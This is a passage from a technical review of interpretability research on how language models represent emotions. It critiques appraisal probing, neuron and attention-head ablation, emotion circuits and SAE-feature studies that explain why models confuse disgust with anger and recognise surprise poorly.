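| Pleasantness up, other-agency down | Pride, with no joy left |
| Pleasantness down, other-agency up | Anger |
| Pleasantness down, other-agency down | Guilt and fear, with no anger left |
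| Pleasantness up, predictability down | Surprise, in place of pride |
| Pleasantness down, predictability down | Fear, relative to anger |

Tak and colleagues report the results for pride and joy inconsistently. Their main text says that combining pleasantness with other-agency produced pride and eliminated joy, but one of their captions gives joy as the result. Their appendix resolves the conflict by specifying that pride replaced joy when they raised pleasantness and lowered other-agency. This also makes more sense, since people are proud of what they did themselves, like the writer who baked the cobbler.

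The match with appraisal theory is impressive for such a small model, but it covers the theory's central example only indirectly. Tak and colleagues introduce their study with the example of self-agency, which should turn sadness into guilt, but the changes they report in detail concern pleasantness, other-agency and predictability. Lowering other-agency made guilt more common, but low other-agency doesn't distinguish guilt from sadness, since the storm story also has it and should lead to sadness. A direct test would raise the writer's responsibility and hold everyone else's constant.

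Raising pleasantness in the early layers made joy and pride less common instead of more, especially when the change was strong. This may be because the appraisal probes also failed in these layers, and a direction from a failed probe may have little to do with pleasantness. That explanation is more likely than later layers merely overwriting the change, which would have left the labels as they were.

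Changing an appraisal had much less effect in the late layers. Tak and colleagues attribute this to appraisal and emotion directions being at right angles there. But if an appraisal has to overlap with an emotion to change the label, a simpler account of the whole pattern is that the appraisal direction is just a weaker form of an emotion direction. Steering with the emotion directions themselves begins to work well only after about layer 9, and their overlap with appraisals fades in the layers after that. Around layers 9 to 11, emotion steering works and the overlap is still present, and these are the layers where changing an appraisal gave sensible results. On this account, raising pleasantness changes the label because it also adds joy and pride, and the model never derives anything from the appraisal.

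### Are appraisals a foundation for emotion?

Tak and colleagues base this claim mostly on the similarities in the early layers. This is their weakest evidence, because the similarities peak in the layers where the appraisal probes work worst.

Probes for an emotion and an appraisal can have similar directions even if the model represents no appraisals. In crowd-enVENT, people who wrote about joy gave high pleasantness ratings, so probes for joy and pleasantness learn to pick out many of the same texts and tend to have similar weights. Their weights would be somewhat similar even if the activations were random numbers, because both probes would fit the same accidental patterns in the training texts. In that case, they would predict poorly on new texts. Training both probes on word counts instead of activations would show how much of the similarity comes from the ratings alone.

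The right angles in the final layers are equally hard to interpret, because a low cosine similarity doesn't show that the model has separated appraisal from emotion. Two probes can have directions at right angles and still make almost the same predictions. This happens if two numbers in an activation nearly always rise and fall together, and one probe reads only the first, with direction (1, 0), while the other reads only the second, with direction (0, 1). In the final layers of Llama 3.2 1B, appraisals and emotions are both still readable, and pleasant events are still mostly joyful ones, so good probes for the two must make related predictions.

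The interventions are better evidence than the geometry because they change the output, but they don't show whether appraisal comes before emotion either. Tak and colleagues concede that appraisals may merely be correlated with emotions, or that emotions may cause appraisals. In the second case, the model would recognise guilt first, perhaps from familiar phrases, and the probe's high reading for responsibility would result from the guilt.

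The existing data are enough to check for this. Angry writers differed in how much they blamed someone else. If the other-agency probe can predict these differences among texts labeled "anger", the activations contain more information about agency than the emotion label implies. If it can't, the probe has probably just learned which emotions usually involve other people.

### An experiment that could establish the order

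A stronger experiment would first train a probe to detect agency in sentences that involve little emotion, such as "I moved the chair" and "My brother moved the chair", so that it couldn't succeed by detecting guilt or anger. The researcher would then run the three gate stories through the model and look for a layer where this probe already distinguishes them but probes for guilt, anger and sadness, including nonlinear ones, do not.

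At that layer, the researcher would first remove from the agency component any overlap with the emotion directions, which the procedure of Tak and colleagues leaves in. They would then replace only the storm story's agency component with that of the story in which the writer left the gate open. If the model derives emotion from agency, guilt should become readable in the later layers and the answer should change from "sadness" to "guilt", while the predicted pleasantness stays about the same. Random changes of equal size should not have this effect. An equally important experiment is the reverse, in which the researcher adds the guilt direction and checks whether the later layers then represent the writer as more responsible. If they do, and changing agency has no effect on guilt, the emotion comes first.

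It would also help to raise other-agency in both an unpleasant story and a pleasant one. This should produce anger in the unpleasant story and something closer to trust or gratitude in the pleasant one, where someone else is now responsible for the good news. A diluted anger direction would push both stories towards anger, so this test could help distinguish the two accounts.

### Fourteen attributes of emotion concepts

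Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, tried removing appraisal information instead of adding it. They were interested in whether language alone can teach emotion concepts to a learner without a body, which psychologists debate. They used RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of each gap.

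The model had 27 yes-or-no tasks, one for each emotion. In each, it had to decide whether a Reddit comment expressed that emotion. Li and colleagues trained a prompt of 100 artificial tokens for each task instead of wording the question themselves. They left the model unchanged and repeated the training 12 times from different starting points. Accuracy ranged from 68% for "realization" to 96% for "gratitude", and was higher for emotions on which human raters agreed more.

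Next, they gave the model each prompt without any comment and recorded 36,864 neurons, the intermediate numbers inside its feed-forward layers. Each neuron thus had 27 values, one for each emotion. To interpret them, the researchers asked people to rate the same 27 emotions on 14 attributes:

- valence and arousal
- resemblance to six typical facial expressions (happy, angry, sad, fearful, surprised and disgusted)
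- six appraisals (control, fairness, self-relatedness, other-relatedness, expectedness and lack of novelty)

The appraisals came from 299 people. Each recalled an event that had caused a particular emotion and rated it on 38 questions, which the researchers condensed into six factors.

A neuron counted as related to fairness, for instance, if emotions that people rated differently on fairness also had different values in that neuron, across all 351 pairs of emotions. Every attribute had related neurons, spread over all the layers. Li and colleagues then set the 1,500 to 6,000 most closely related neurons to zero while the model judged new comments. This lowered accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons. The difference was clearest at 4,000 neurons, about 11% of the total, and was significant for 12 of the 14 attributes for at least one number of zeroed neurons. Attributes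 that mattered more when people judged how similar two emotions are also tended to matter more in the model, with an average correlation of 0.47.

RoBERTa therefore relies on neurons whose values follow the distinctions people make between emotions. The researchers chose these neurons by their response to prompts that contained no event to appraise, so the neurons reflect what the model associates with remorse in general. They don't show that the model appraises the events in a comment, for example by working out whether the commenter is to blame.

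The damage is also hard to assign to single attributes. Fourteen groups of 4,000 neurons total 56,000, more than the model has, so the groups must overlap, even though Li and colleagues found that the most relevant neurons for different attributes tended to be distinct. The two attributes with no significant effect were resemblance to a disgusted face and self-relatedness, which seems the closest of the six to the judgement that separates guilt from sadness. If the model used appraisals as the theory describes, losing the self-related neurons should have impaired its inference of remorse and pride more than its inference of amusement, for example. The researchers found no evidence of such differences, but their test looked for separate clusters of emotions among only 27 values and could easily have missed a gradual difference.

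### Later studies of appraisal in models

Most later work examines the appraisals that models state, and agency is a weak point there too. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including OpenAI's o3, associated emotions with how well an event served a person's goals. But Llama 3's ratings of the person's accountability and of someone else's did not differ significantly across six emotions. The ratings from o3, Gemma and Mistral did differ, but the differences did not reliably match the emotions that the theory links to accountability. A model could therefore pass an appraisal test based on pleasantness without being able to separate guilt from sadness. The other-agency results in Llama 3.2 1B are more encouraging, although a direction in a model's activations can affect its emotion labels even if the model rates agency poorly when asked.

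*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) provides weak evidence that a model's stated appraisals may come from the emotion label. 72 people and eight models rated 270 everyday scenarios on 17 appraisals. The scenarios covered 15 emotions, and every prompt named the emotion that the reader should imagine feeling. The models' ratings varied less than people's within each emotion and differed more between emotions. A model that partly filled in its ratings from a stereotype of guilt or pride would produce this pattern. Naming the emotion encourages such stereotyping, but the models' ratings remained more sharply divided than people's when the researchers provided less emotional information. These results come from answers to questions, so they don't show the order of events inside the network.

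*CAREBench* (2026) comes closer to an intervention. It gives a model a scenario with a written explanation of how the person appraised it, then replaces that explanation with one from an outside reader who rated the appraisal on the opposite side of the scale. It tests whether the model's appraisal ratings and predicted emotions change as people's did. *CAREBench* notes that even a good match would not prove causal reasoning. The new explanation also changes the wording, and the model could infer the emotion directly from the new words.

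Other researchers make the model appraise the situation first. *From Surface to Depth* (2026) describes a system for images and text that has a separate appraisal step between what it observes and the emotion it names, and *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes prompts based on appraisal theory. These methods may improve the answers, but the designers set the order, so they can't show what a model does when it answers "sadness" without being told to appraise first.

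Keeman's experiments come closest to finding an order of steps inside ordinary models. They suggest that models detect that a text is emotionally significant before they identify the emotion. Keeman compares this to the rapid first stage of appraisal, in which a person registers that something matters before working out how, but acknowledges that the comparison is an analogy. Significance is also a much coarser judgement than agency. All three gate stories are emotionally significant, so this first stage could not distinguish the guilty writer from the sad one.

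## Which neurons and attention heads carry an emotion?

Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 feed-forward neurons and 512 attention heads, and it must use some of them to infer an emotion. Several teams have tried to find out which ones, mostly in larger models.

A feed-forward layer first computes a long list of numbers, its neurons, and then combines them into an output. If gⱼ is the activity of neuron j and wⱼ is a fixed direction that belongs to that neuron, the output is

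m = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + g₃w₃ + …

A neuron whose activity is zero adds nothing, so researchers remove a neuron by setting its g to zero.

### What makes a neuron an emotion neuron?

A neuron that is active in disgusted texts might respond to disgust, to food or to the word "ugh". To count as a disgust neuron, it should be active mainly for disgust. Removing it should also harm the recognition of disgust more than that of other emotions, and more than removing random neurons would. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use these two comparisons in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* to decide whether a group of neurons matters for an emotion.

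If removing the neurons impairs the model equally on other emotions, they probably do something more general, such as helping the model understand the question. If removing random neurons does as much harm, the model is sensitive to any damage. Removing a single neuron rarely changes an answer, so researchers usually remove hundreds or thousands at once, and the standard applies to the group rather than to each neuron.

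### Emotion neurons in Llama 3.1

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, searched for emotion neurons in the instruction-tuned 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write about 300,000 two-line dialogues, ten for each combination of 5,040 topics and Ekman's six emotions. They kept a dialogue only if the intended emotion and the guesses of three models mostly agreed, which removed about 3%. Pairing every topic with every emotion kept them from mistaking a neuron that responds to hospitals for one that responds to sadness.

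For each neuron, the researchers calculated the share of tokens on which it was active in the dialogues for each emotion. They scaled the six shares to add up to 1, giving pₑ for emotion e, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₑ ln pₑ

Entropy is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated on few emotions. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy became the emotion neurons.

However, a neuron that is active for few emotions may not be specific to one. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of the tokens in angry dialogues and 2% in each of the other five kinds. Its scaled shares are 0.75 for anger and 0.05 for each other emotion, so its entropy is 0.96. A second neuron, active equally often for anger and disgust and never otherwise, has an entropy of 0.69. The method therefore ranks the second neuron above the first, even though its activity doesn't distinguish anger from disgust.

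The results fit this. The 8B model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so the selected 1% is roughly 4,600. The groups for the six emotions add up to 9,069, so the average selected neuron belongs to about two groups. Anger and disgust overlap by 48% in the 8B model and 43% in the 70B model, while happiness overlaps with either of them by 4% to 8% in the 8B model.

Removing the disgust group from the 8B model lowered its accuracy on disgusted dialogues from 96% to 37%. But removing the happiness group hardly affected accuracy on happy dialogues, and removing the anger group slightly raised accuracy on angry ones. In the 70B model, however, accuracy on disgust barely changed. Accuracy on surprise fell from 93% to 74%, and neurons in the middle layers accounted for about half of that drop. Anger and fear each lost only around 2% of their original accuracy.

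Lee and colleagues suggest that when removing neurons has no effect, other neurons are compensating. That may be true, but removal would also have no effect if the happiness group had little to do with recognising happiness. Removal experiments can't test whether emotion neurons exist if a drop in accuracy is taken as evidence for them and the lack of a drop is put down to compensation.

The contrast between disgust and anger in the 8B model is odd because the two groups share nearly half their neurons. After the researchers removed the disgust neurons, the model mostly mistook disgust for anger. It may have lost the ability to recognise disgust, or it may have begun answering "anger" whenever the two were close, which would also explain why accuracy on anger didn't suffer. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often the altered model wrongly answers "anger" across all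 kinds of dialogue.

The study does not report a control in which random neurons were removed. Removing so few neurons at random probably would not cause a fall of 59 percentage points, but it could cause the 2% losses. The dialogues also express emotion explicitly, and their writer was instructed to convey it vividly. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to wording such as "gross" or "how dare you" rather than to disgust or anger. Only tests on texts without such wording could rule this out.

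### Choosing neurons by a better rule

Experiments on models that take speech as input showed more clearly how much the results depend on the rule for selecting neurons. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) compared four rules in three such models. The models were given a recording and chose the speaker's emotion from numbered options, whose order changed each time. If the models had to write the emotion's name instead, neurons that merely promote the word "disgust" would look like disgust neurons.

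For each emotion, the researchers removed the 0.5% of neurons that a rule ranked highest, then measured accuracy on that emotion and on the others. The table shows the changes in accuracy for one model, Audio Flamingo 3, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of recordings.

| Neurons removed | Same emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Most often active for the emotion | −34.6 | −35.3 |
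| Lowest entropy | −6.5 | −1.9 |
| Activity differs most from the neuron's average over emotions | −15.2 | −2.0 |
| Activity exceeds that for the next emotion by the most | −14.6 | +0.7 |

Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing the most active neurons lowers accuracy the most, but it does so on everything, so they are not emotion neurons. The last rule works best because it measures what the definition requires, a preference for one emotion over its closest rival. In the other two models, removing the neurons it selected lowered accuracy on the chosen emotion by 12 and 14 points and slightly raised accuracy on the others. Removing neurons selected by entropy, the rule that Lee and colleagues used, had almost no effect in those two models.

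Entropy ignores how often a neuron is active, so it can select neurons that are nearly always off, and setting those to zero changes little. This could explain some of the missing effects in Llama 3.1 without any compensation, though a test on speech can't settle the question for text. In the speech models, the layers where the selected neurons clustered also depended partly on the selection rule, so the concentration that Lee and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B may partly reflect their use of entropy.

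The speech experiments are the best evidence so far that small groups of neurons can be specific to an emotion, though the specificity is only partial. When the researchers removed more neurons, recognition of the chosen emotion got worse, but so did recognition of the others.

### A circuit for replying in anger

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* tries to combine neurons and attention heads into a circuit for each emotion. Its main model is Llama 3.2 3B, which has 8,192 neurons and 24 heads in each layer.

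The researchers began with 160 neutral everyday scenarios, such as submitting a weekly report to a manager. Each had a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, which made 480 texts without emotion words. The model replied to every text six times, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger". Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged that the style of 99% of the replies matched the instruction.

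From the successful runs, the researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt. If x(s, e) is this activation for text s and emotion e, the emotion's share of it is

d(s, e) = x(s, e) − average of x(s, k) over all six emotions k

The subtraction cancels what the six runs have in common, including the manager and the report. The emotion direction vₑ for that layer comes from averaging d over all the texts, removing what the emotions still share, and rescaling the result to length 1.

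It doesn't cancel the instruction, however. The instruction contains an emotion word, and that word is what differs between the runs. The study's lay summary nevertheless attributes any differences between the runs to the emotion mechanism itself, because the texts contain no emotion words. A probe could already separate the six emotions perfectly at the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the text. In the early layers, the directions may therefore represent little more than the emotion word in the instruction, such as "anger".

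To score neurons, the researchers used the fact that a feed-forward layer's output is a sum. Neuron j adds gⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, so its contribution along the emotion direction is

cⱼ = gⱼ (wⱼ · vₑ)

If a neuron has activity 3 and the dot product of its direction with the anger direction is 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to anger. A neuron with activity 10 contributes nothing if its direction is at right angles to the anger direction. The researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by their average contribution over all successful runs, without having to remove any neurons.

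For attention heads, "Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models" set one head to zero at a time and measured how far the residual stream's projection onto the emotion direction fell immediately after that head's layer. Because an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, the fall equals what the head itself added along the direction. It doesn't show whether later layers use that contribution.

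Next, the researchers removed the top-ranked neurons in every layer while the model processed new scenarios. The total projection onto the emotion directions dropped sharply when they removed the first two to four neurons per layer, then levelled off as they removed more. Removing random neurons had little effect. This shows that a few neurons per layer produce most of the projection in Llama. However, the researchers had chosen the neurons by this same projection and didn't report whether the replies became less angry, so the result doesn't show that the model needs these neurons to write angrily.

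The results for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, are weaker, especially for attention heads. Removing one random head per layer lowered the projection by 129 on the paper's scale. For every emotion except surprise, this was a larger drop than removing the top-ranked head caused. When ten heads per layer were removed, the drop was 375 to 515 for top-ranked heads and 358 for random heads. Most of these heads would fail or barely pass the standard used for emotion neurons.

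### Putting the circuit together

A good neuron in an unimportant layer may have little influence on the reply. The researchers therefore measured the influence of each of the 56 attention and feed-forward layers separately. They added a small push along that layer's emotion direction and recorded how far the final activation moved along a reference direction, an average over layers 21 to 25. If the push has size ασ, where σ is the usual size of the layer's output, and the final shift is Δs, then the layer's influence is

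I = Δs / (ασ)

The circuit for each emotion contains 560 components, an average of ten per layer when MLP and attention layers are counted separately. Every layer gets a minimum number, and the rest go to the more influential layers. Within each layer, the researchers chose the highest-ranked neurons or heads. They didn't test whether the chosen components pass information to one another, so "circuit" here refers more to a set of selected components than to a map of how they connect.

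The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap 0.06) but many attention heads (0.45). The study concludes that neurons are specific to emotions while heads form shared pathways. The result for neurons is convincing, given how many there are to choose from. The result for heads is less convincing because, if each attention layer got the average of ten components, two random selections from its 24 heads would have about four in common.

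To use a circuit, the researchers dropped the instruction and shifted each chosen component's activity by the average difference the emotion had made. They compared this with the instruction alone and with plain steering, which added the emotion direction to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20. The table shows how often the reply expressed the intended emotion in new scenarios.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
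|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 99.0% | 92% |
| Plain steering | 91.2% | 33% |
| Circuit | 99.7% | 66% |

For Llama, the circuit's advantage over the instruction is about 20 replies out of 2,880. Its advantage over steering is larger and comes mostly from surprise, where steering worked 68% of the time and the circuit worked every time. But the circuit also acted on all the layers, so the comparison doesn't show that selecting particular neurons and heads caused the improvement. Changing 560 random components would have been a useful control, but the study's random controls cover only the projection.

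In Qwen, the circuit did worse than a simple instruction even after the researchers doubled its strength. It produced disgust every time but anger only 18% of the time. The researchers suggest that safety training makes it harder to elicit negative emotions from this model. That may explain why steering almost never produced anger or fear, but not why the circuit was so successful with disgust.

### Do reading and expressing use the same parts?

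The circuits concern the expression of emotion. In one run, the model was told to reply angrily to a scenario in which a team's ideas led to a successful product launch. A person in that situation would probably be pleased, so the anger direction from such runs represents the emotion the model was instructed to express, not the one a reader would infer. Lee and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the model names the emotion in somebody else's dialogue.

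Some overlap between the neurons used to read emotion and those used to write it is plausible. A model writing an angry letter also reads its own earlier words at every step, and a separate representation of anger for this would be redundant. But none of these studies removes neurons that matter for reading emotion while the model writes, or neurons that matter for writing emotion while it reads.

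The nearest test in text concerns directions. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted vectors for about 20 emotions from passages that a model read and from stories that it wrote. He calculated how similar every pair of emotions was within each set, then compared the two sets of similarities. Their rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the method is too unstable to show how much of the difference between the two sets comes from reading versus writing. When he used only written stories and changed only practical settings, such as the number of stories and the token at which he took the activation, the correlation was even lower, at 0.02 and 0.03.

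*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports that vectors from written text were more distinct from one another in all seven cases that could be compared. Stories written to express an emotion may express it more strongly than the passages did, so explaining this difference doesn't require separate parts either.

For speech, most of the necessary data already exist. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) identifies neurons that are active when a model repeats a sentence in a chosen emotion. Strengthening them made the emotion easier to hear, and listeners preferred the altered recordings in 62% of comparisons. Two of the three models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, are also in the study of speech recognition, so someone could test whether removing the neurons found for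 either task affects the other.

Zhao and colleagues identified neurons while models recognised emotions in voices, and found that these neurons also affected recognition of the same emotions in faces. Neurons identified with faces likewise affected recognition in voices. Both tasks involve recognising emotions, so the result shows that neurons are shared between kinds of input, but not whether they also affect how models express emotions.

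In models that describe pictures, neurons and attention heads may play different roles depending on their layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, found neurons in the middle layers that encode causes, such as "killing", and neurons in later layers that encode the emotion, such as "angry". The heads that gather emotional cues in the middle layers are mostly specific to one emotion or to the negative ones, while the heads that later guide the description serve all four emotions tested.

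### Neurons with more than one function

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which limits what any ablation can prove. Suppose a neuron is active on both sad texts and medical reports. Removing it lowers accuracy on sadness more than removing a random neuron would, and leaves accuracy on joy and anger intact. The neuron therefore appears specific to sadness, but removing it also makes the model worse at medical reports, which only a separate test would reveal. Neither Lee and colleagues nor *Do LLMs "Feel"?* reports how ablation affects tasks without emotion.

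*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes how altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities. If a group of emotion neurons happened to include a few of these, altering the group would make the model's accuracy on emotions collapse along with its other language abilities.

*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* argues that ordinary ablation can't reliably establish what a neuron does because its results are so counterintuitive. It proposes filtering the neurons, weakening them instead of setting them to zero, and adjusting the procedure based on feedback. Weakening may avoid some side effects. But if researchers adjust the procedure until it impairs the expected emotion, it no longer independently tests whether the neurons belong to that emotion. Another approach is to remove SAE features instead of single neurons, since these features are meant to separate functions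 that share a neuron.

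## Why do models recognise some emotions better than others?

The most detailed explanation so far of why models recognise some emotions well and others badly comes from SAE features. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief asked seven models (Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Gemma 2 and four of Gemma 3) which of Ekman's six emotions each of 9,870 texts expressed. The models answered zero-shot, meaning without solved examples in the prompt. Their average scores were between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, but only 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise.

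These are F1 scores, or 2PR / (P + R), where P is how often a model is right when it names an emotion and R is the share of that emotion's texts that it finds. A model that finds 30% of the texts that express disgust and is right 90% of the time when it answers "disgust" has an F1 of 0.45, and so does a model that finds 90% of them but is right only 30% of the time. The first model answers "disgust" too rarely and the second too often, so the score alone doesn't show what needs fixing.

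### Finding the features

Shu and colleagues narrowed down the candidate SAE features using their activity at the last token of the prompt. They then ablated the remaining features one at a time and measured how much each emotion's logit changed. They used entropy to find features that were selective for particular emotions, as Lee and colleagues had done for neurons. Finally, they looked for the smallest set of features whose combined effect barely changed when more were added.

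They analysed each Gemma 3 model with two SAEs, which makes 11 combinations of model and SAE. The final sets contain 251 distinct features on average, and the sets for the six emotions add up to 291, so most features belong to only one emotion. The average emotion neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, belonged to about two groups. A few features clearly have other functions. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a feature that responds to colons affects five of the six emotions.

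The table shows how many features each emotion has and how much ablating one of them lowers that emotion's logit, averaged over the 11 combinations. The F1 scores are averages over the seven models and three rewordings of the prompt, so they differ somewhat from the scores above.

| Emotion | Features | Average effect of one feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
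| Anger | 40 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Surprise and fear depend on a few strong features, while disgust depends on many weak ones. Ablating an average surprise feature cuts the odds of "surprise" relative to a label whose logit stays the same by two-thirds. Ablating an average disgust feature cuts the odds of "disgust" by only a quarter.

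The researchers also compared how strongly each emotion's set of features was active on the same texts. Disgust features were often active together with anger features, and surprise features with joy features. This overlap suggests how the errors arise. If a text about a lying colleague activates both the disgust and the anger features, the model is likely to answer "anger" even if the writer chose "disgust", because each anger feature has about twice the effect of a disgust feature.

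### From one layer to the next

Shu and colleagues tested whole sets of features in two ways. They ablated an emotion's features in one layer and counted how often the model stopped giving that answer, and they patched the features into other runs and counted how often the model switched to that emotion. These rates depend on how close the decision was. If "fear" leads by three points, lowering its score by two points doesn't change the answer, but if "disgust" is only just ahead of "anger", lowering its score by half a point can change the answer to "anger".

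A third test uses the logits themselves, and it shows how far the features in one layer work through those in the next. The researchers ablated the features for fear, say, in one layer, which made the fear features in the following layer less active and lowered the logit of "fear". They then repeated the ablation but restored the following layer's fear features to their original activity. The recovery ratio is the share of the lost logit that this brings back:

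recovery = (restored − ablated) / (clean − ablated)

Suppose the logit is 10 in the original run, 6 after the ablation and 9 after the restoration. The recovery ratio is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75, so three quarters of the first layer's effect passes through the second layer's selected features.

On average, the ratio was 0.91 for fear, 0.65 for disgust, and between 0.76 and 0.80 for the other four emotions. About a third of the effect of disgust features therefore takes some other route, which is consistent with a scattered representation. But surprise has about the same ratio (0.77) as sadness, which the models recognise far better.

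A high ratio also doesn't show that one layer computes something new from the previous one. These SAEs describe the residual stream, which carries information forward unless a later layer changes it. In Gemma 2 2B, layers 18, 21 and 22 all have features described in almost the same way, as expressions of fear and anxiety. These may well be the same direction found in three layers. If so, restoring a later copy would undo the effect of removing an earlier one.

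### Repairing the weak emotions

If the weak features cause the errors, strengthening them should help. Shu and colleagues left each model unchanged and learned a factor sᵢ for every selected feature, so that its activity fᵢ became sᵢfᵢ. They trained the factors on 400 texts per emotion to minimise

L = L_CE + αD_KL + λ Σ |sᵢ − 1|

The first term penalises wrong emotion labels, the second penalises changes to the model's predictions of other words, and the third keeps most factors close to 1. The constants α and λ weight the second and third terms.

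The next table compares the results with the zero-shot scores and with the scores from a prompt that contained one solved example per emotion. The EmoEvent and XED datasets were not used in training.

| F1 | Zero-shot | Six solved examples | Rescaled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Surprise | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Average of all six emotions | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
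| EmoEvent, average | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| XED, average | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Rescaling barely changed the models' scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the gain on the main dataset depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompt in three ways without retraining the factors, the average score over all emotions rose by only about 0.05, half as much as with the original wording. Surprise rose from 0.27 to 0.35, anger fell slightly, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B got worse overall.

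In Gemma 2 2B, rescaling the features with just five texts for each of the six emotions gave nearly the full improvement. Thirty texts can hardly teach a model what disgust is, so rescaling probably changes how readily the model gives an answer it already has evidence for. If so, adding one learned constant to the final logit of each emotion label might work just as well, and would be much simpler. If it did, we would learn little from the improvement about how the model represents disgust.

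Amplifying an emotion's features had opposite effects on the two poorly recognised emotions, disgust and surprise. In Gemma 2 9B, strongly amplifying the disgust features in layer 34 raised the score for disgust from 0.44 to 0.69 and the score for the other emotions from 0.63 to 0.68. Doing the same with the surprise features lowered the score for surprise from 0.34 to 0.21 and the score for the other emotions from 0.63 to 0.48. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying the surprise features in layer 27 halved the score for the other emotions. Gentle amplification in these layers did little harm but raised the score for surprise by a few hundredths at most.

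Disgust and surprise probably have low F1 scores for different reasons. The models seem to answer "disgust" too rarely, so amplifying disgust recovers disgusted texts that would otherwise be labelled "anger". Surprise features are also active in texts about other emotions, so amplifying them probably makes the models answer "surprise" for many of those texts too. However, strong amplification of disgust in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B also lowered the score for disgust, from 0.49 to 0.29.

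### Is concentration the reason?

The number and strength of the features do not predict which emotions a model recognises. Surprise has the strongest features and the lowest score. Sadness has almost as many features as disgust, and they are almost as weak, yet models recognise sadness well. Over the six emotions in the first table, the rank correlation between the average effect of an emotion's features and its F1 score is −0.14. Without surprise it is 0.5, but with five emotions that could easily be chance.

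Comparing Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B doesn't support the explanation either. Disgust has 38 features with an average effect of 0.16 in the 2B model, and 86 features with an average effect of 0.11 in the 9B model. The larger model nevertheless recognises disgust much better, scoring 0.51 on the reworded prompts, while the smaller one scores 0.26. The comparison is rough, because individual features have less effect in the larger model for every emotion.

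Concentration also depends on the SAE. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, fear has 20 features with an average effect of 2.07 under one SAE, the strongest of the six emotions, but 103 features with an average effect of 0.20 under the other, the weakest of the six. The model's ability to recognise fear is the same in both cases. The finding for disgust is more consistent, since its features have the lowest average effect in ten of the 11 combinations.

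Overlap between emotions is therefore the better candidate explanation, and it also predicts which emotions a model will confuse. But the overlap could come from the texts as much as from the model. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that features for two emotions may be active together because the writer felt both.

### Disgust and anger

People also confuse disgust and anger. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019) presents enISEAR, one of the collections in the study. People described an event that had made them feel a given emotion, and other people then guessed the emotion. These readers mistook disgust for anger 25% of the time. At least three of five readers recognised the disgust in only 84 of 143 texts, compared with 130 of 143 in a German collection made the same way.

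The researchers suspect that the difference comes from what the words mean. German writers who were asked about "Ekel" mostly described physical repulsion, while English writers also used "disgust" for behaviour they found outrageous. In an earlier study, *The theoretical versus the lay meaning of disgust*, Nabi (2002) asked 140 undergraduates to recall emotional experiences and varied the word in the question. According to the results reproduced in *Disgust*, a textbook chapter, 75% of those asked about "disgust" described something like unfair treatment or a lie, which Nabi classed as anger, compared with 8% of those asked when they had felt "grossed out".

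Moral and physical disgust may even be different emotions. Lee and Ellsworth argue in *Maggots and morals* that moral disgust resembles anger, because both involve blaming another person for violating a norm and wanting to punish them, while physical disgust is closer to fear.

The disgust features in Gemma 2 2B divide in a similar way. One cluster is most active on texts about spoiled nuts, live worms and noisy eating, and another on texts about cruelty, insults and obscene books. If one label covers two kinds of event, a model plausibly needs more features for it, each useful for fewer texts. The weak and scattered features for disgust may therefore reflect how English speakers use the word.

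Joy also splits into two clusters, though, and the models recognise it best. One cluster responds to achievements, such as getting into university, and the other mostly to shared or enjoyable experiences, such as a trip to the aquarium. Competition between labels explains the contrast with disgust, rather than the number of features. No other label on the list suits either kind of joy, whereas "anger" suits moral disgust quite well. If the list included "pride", the models might begin to miss joyful texts about exam results.

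When anger and disgust compete, either label can win. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* describes anger features that overshadow disgust, but *TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotionally worded reasoning problems, found the reverse in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model labelled 44% of the angry texts as disgusted, compared with 15% for people, and rarely misread disgust. A model's general tendency to use one label over the other would explain both results, as well as why so few texts are enough to correct the imbalance.

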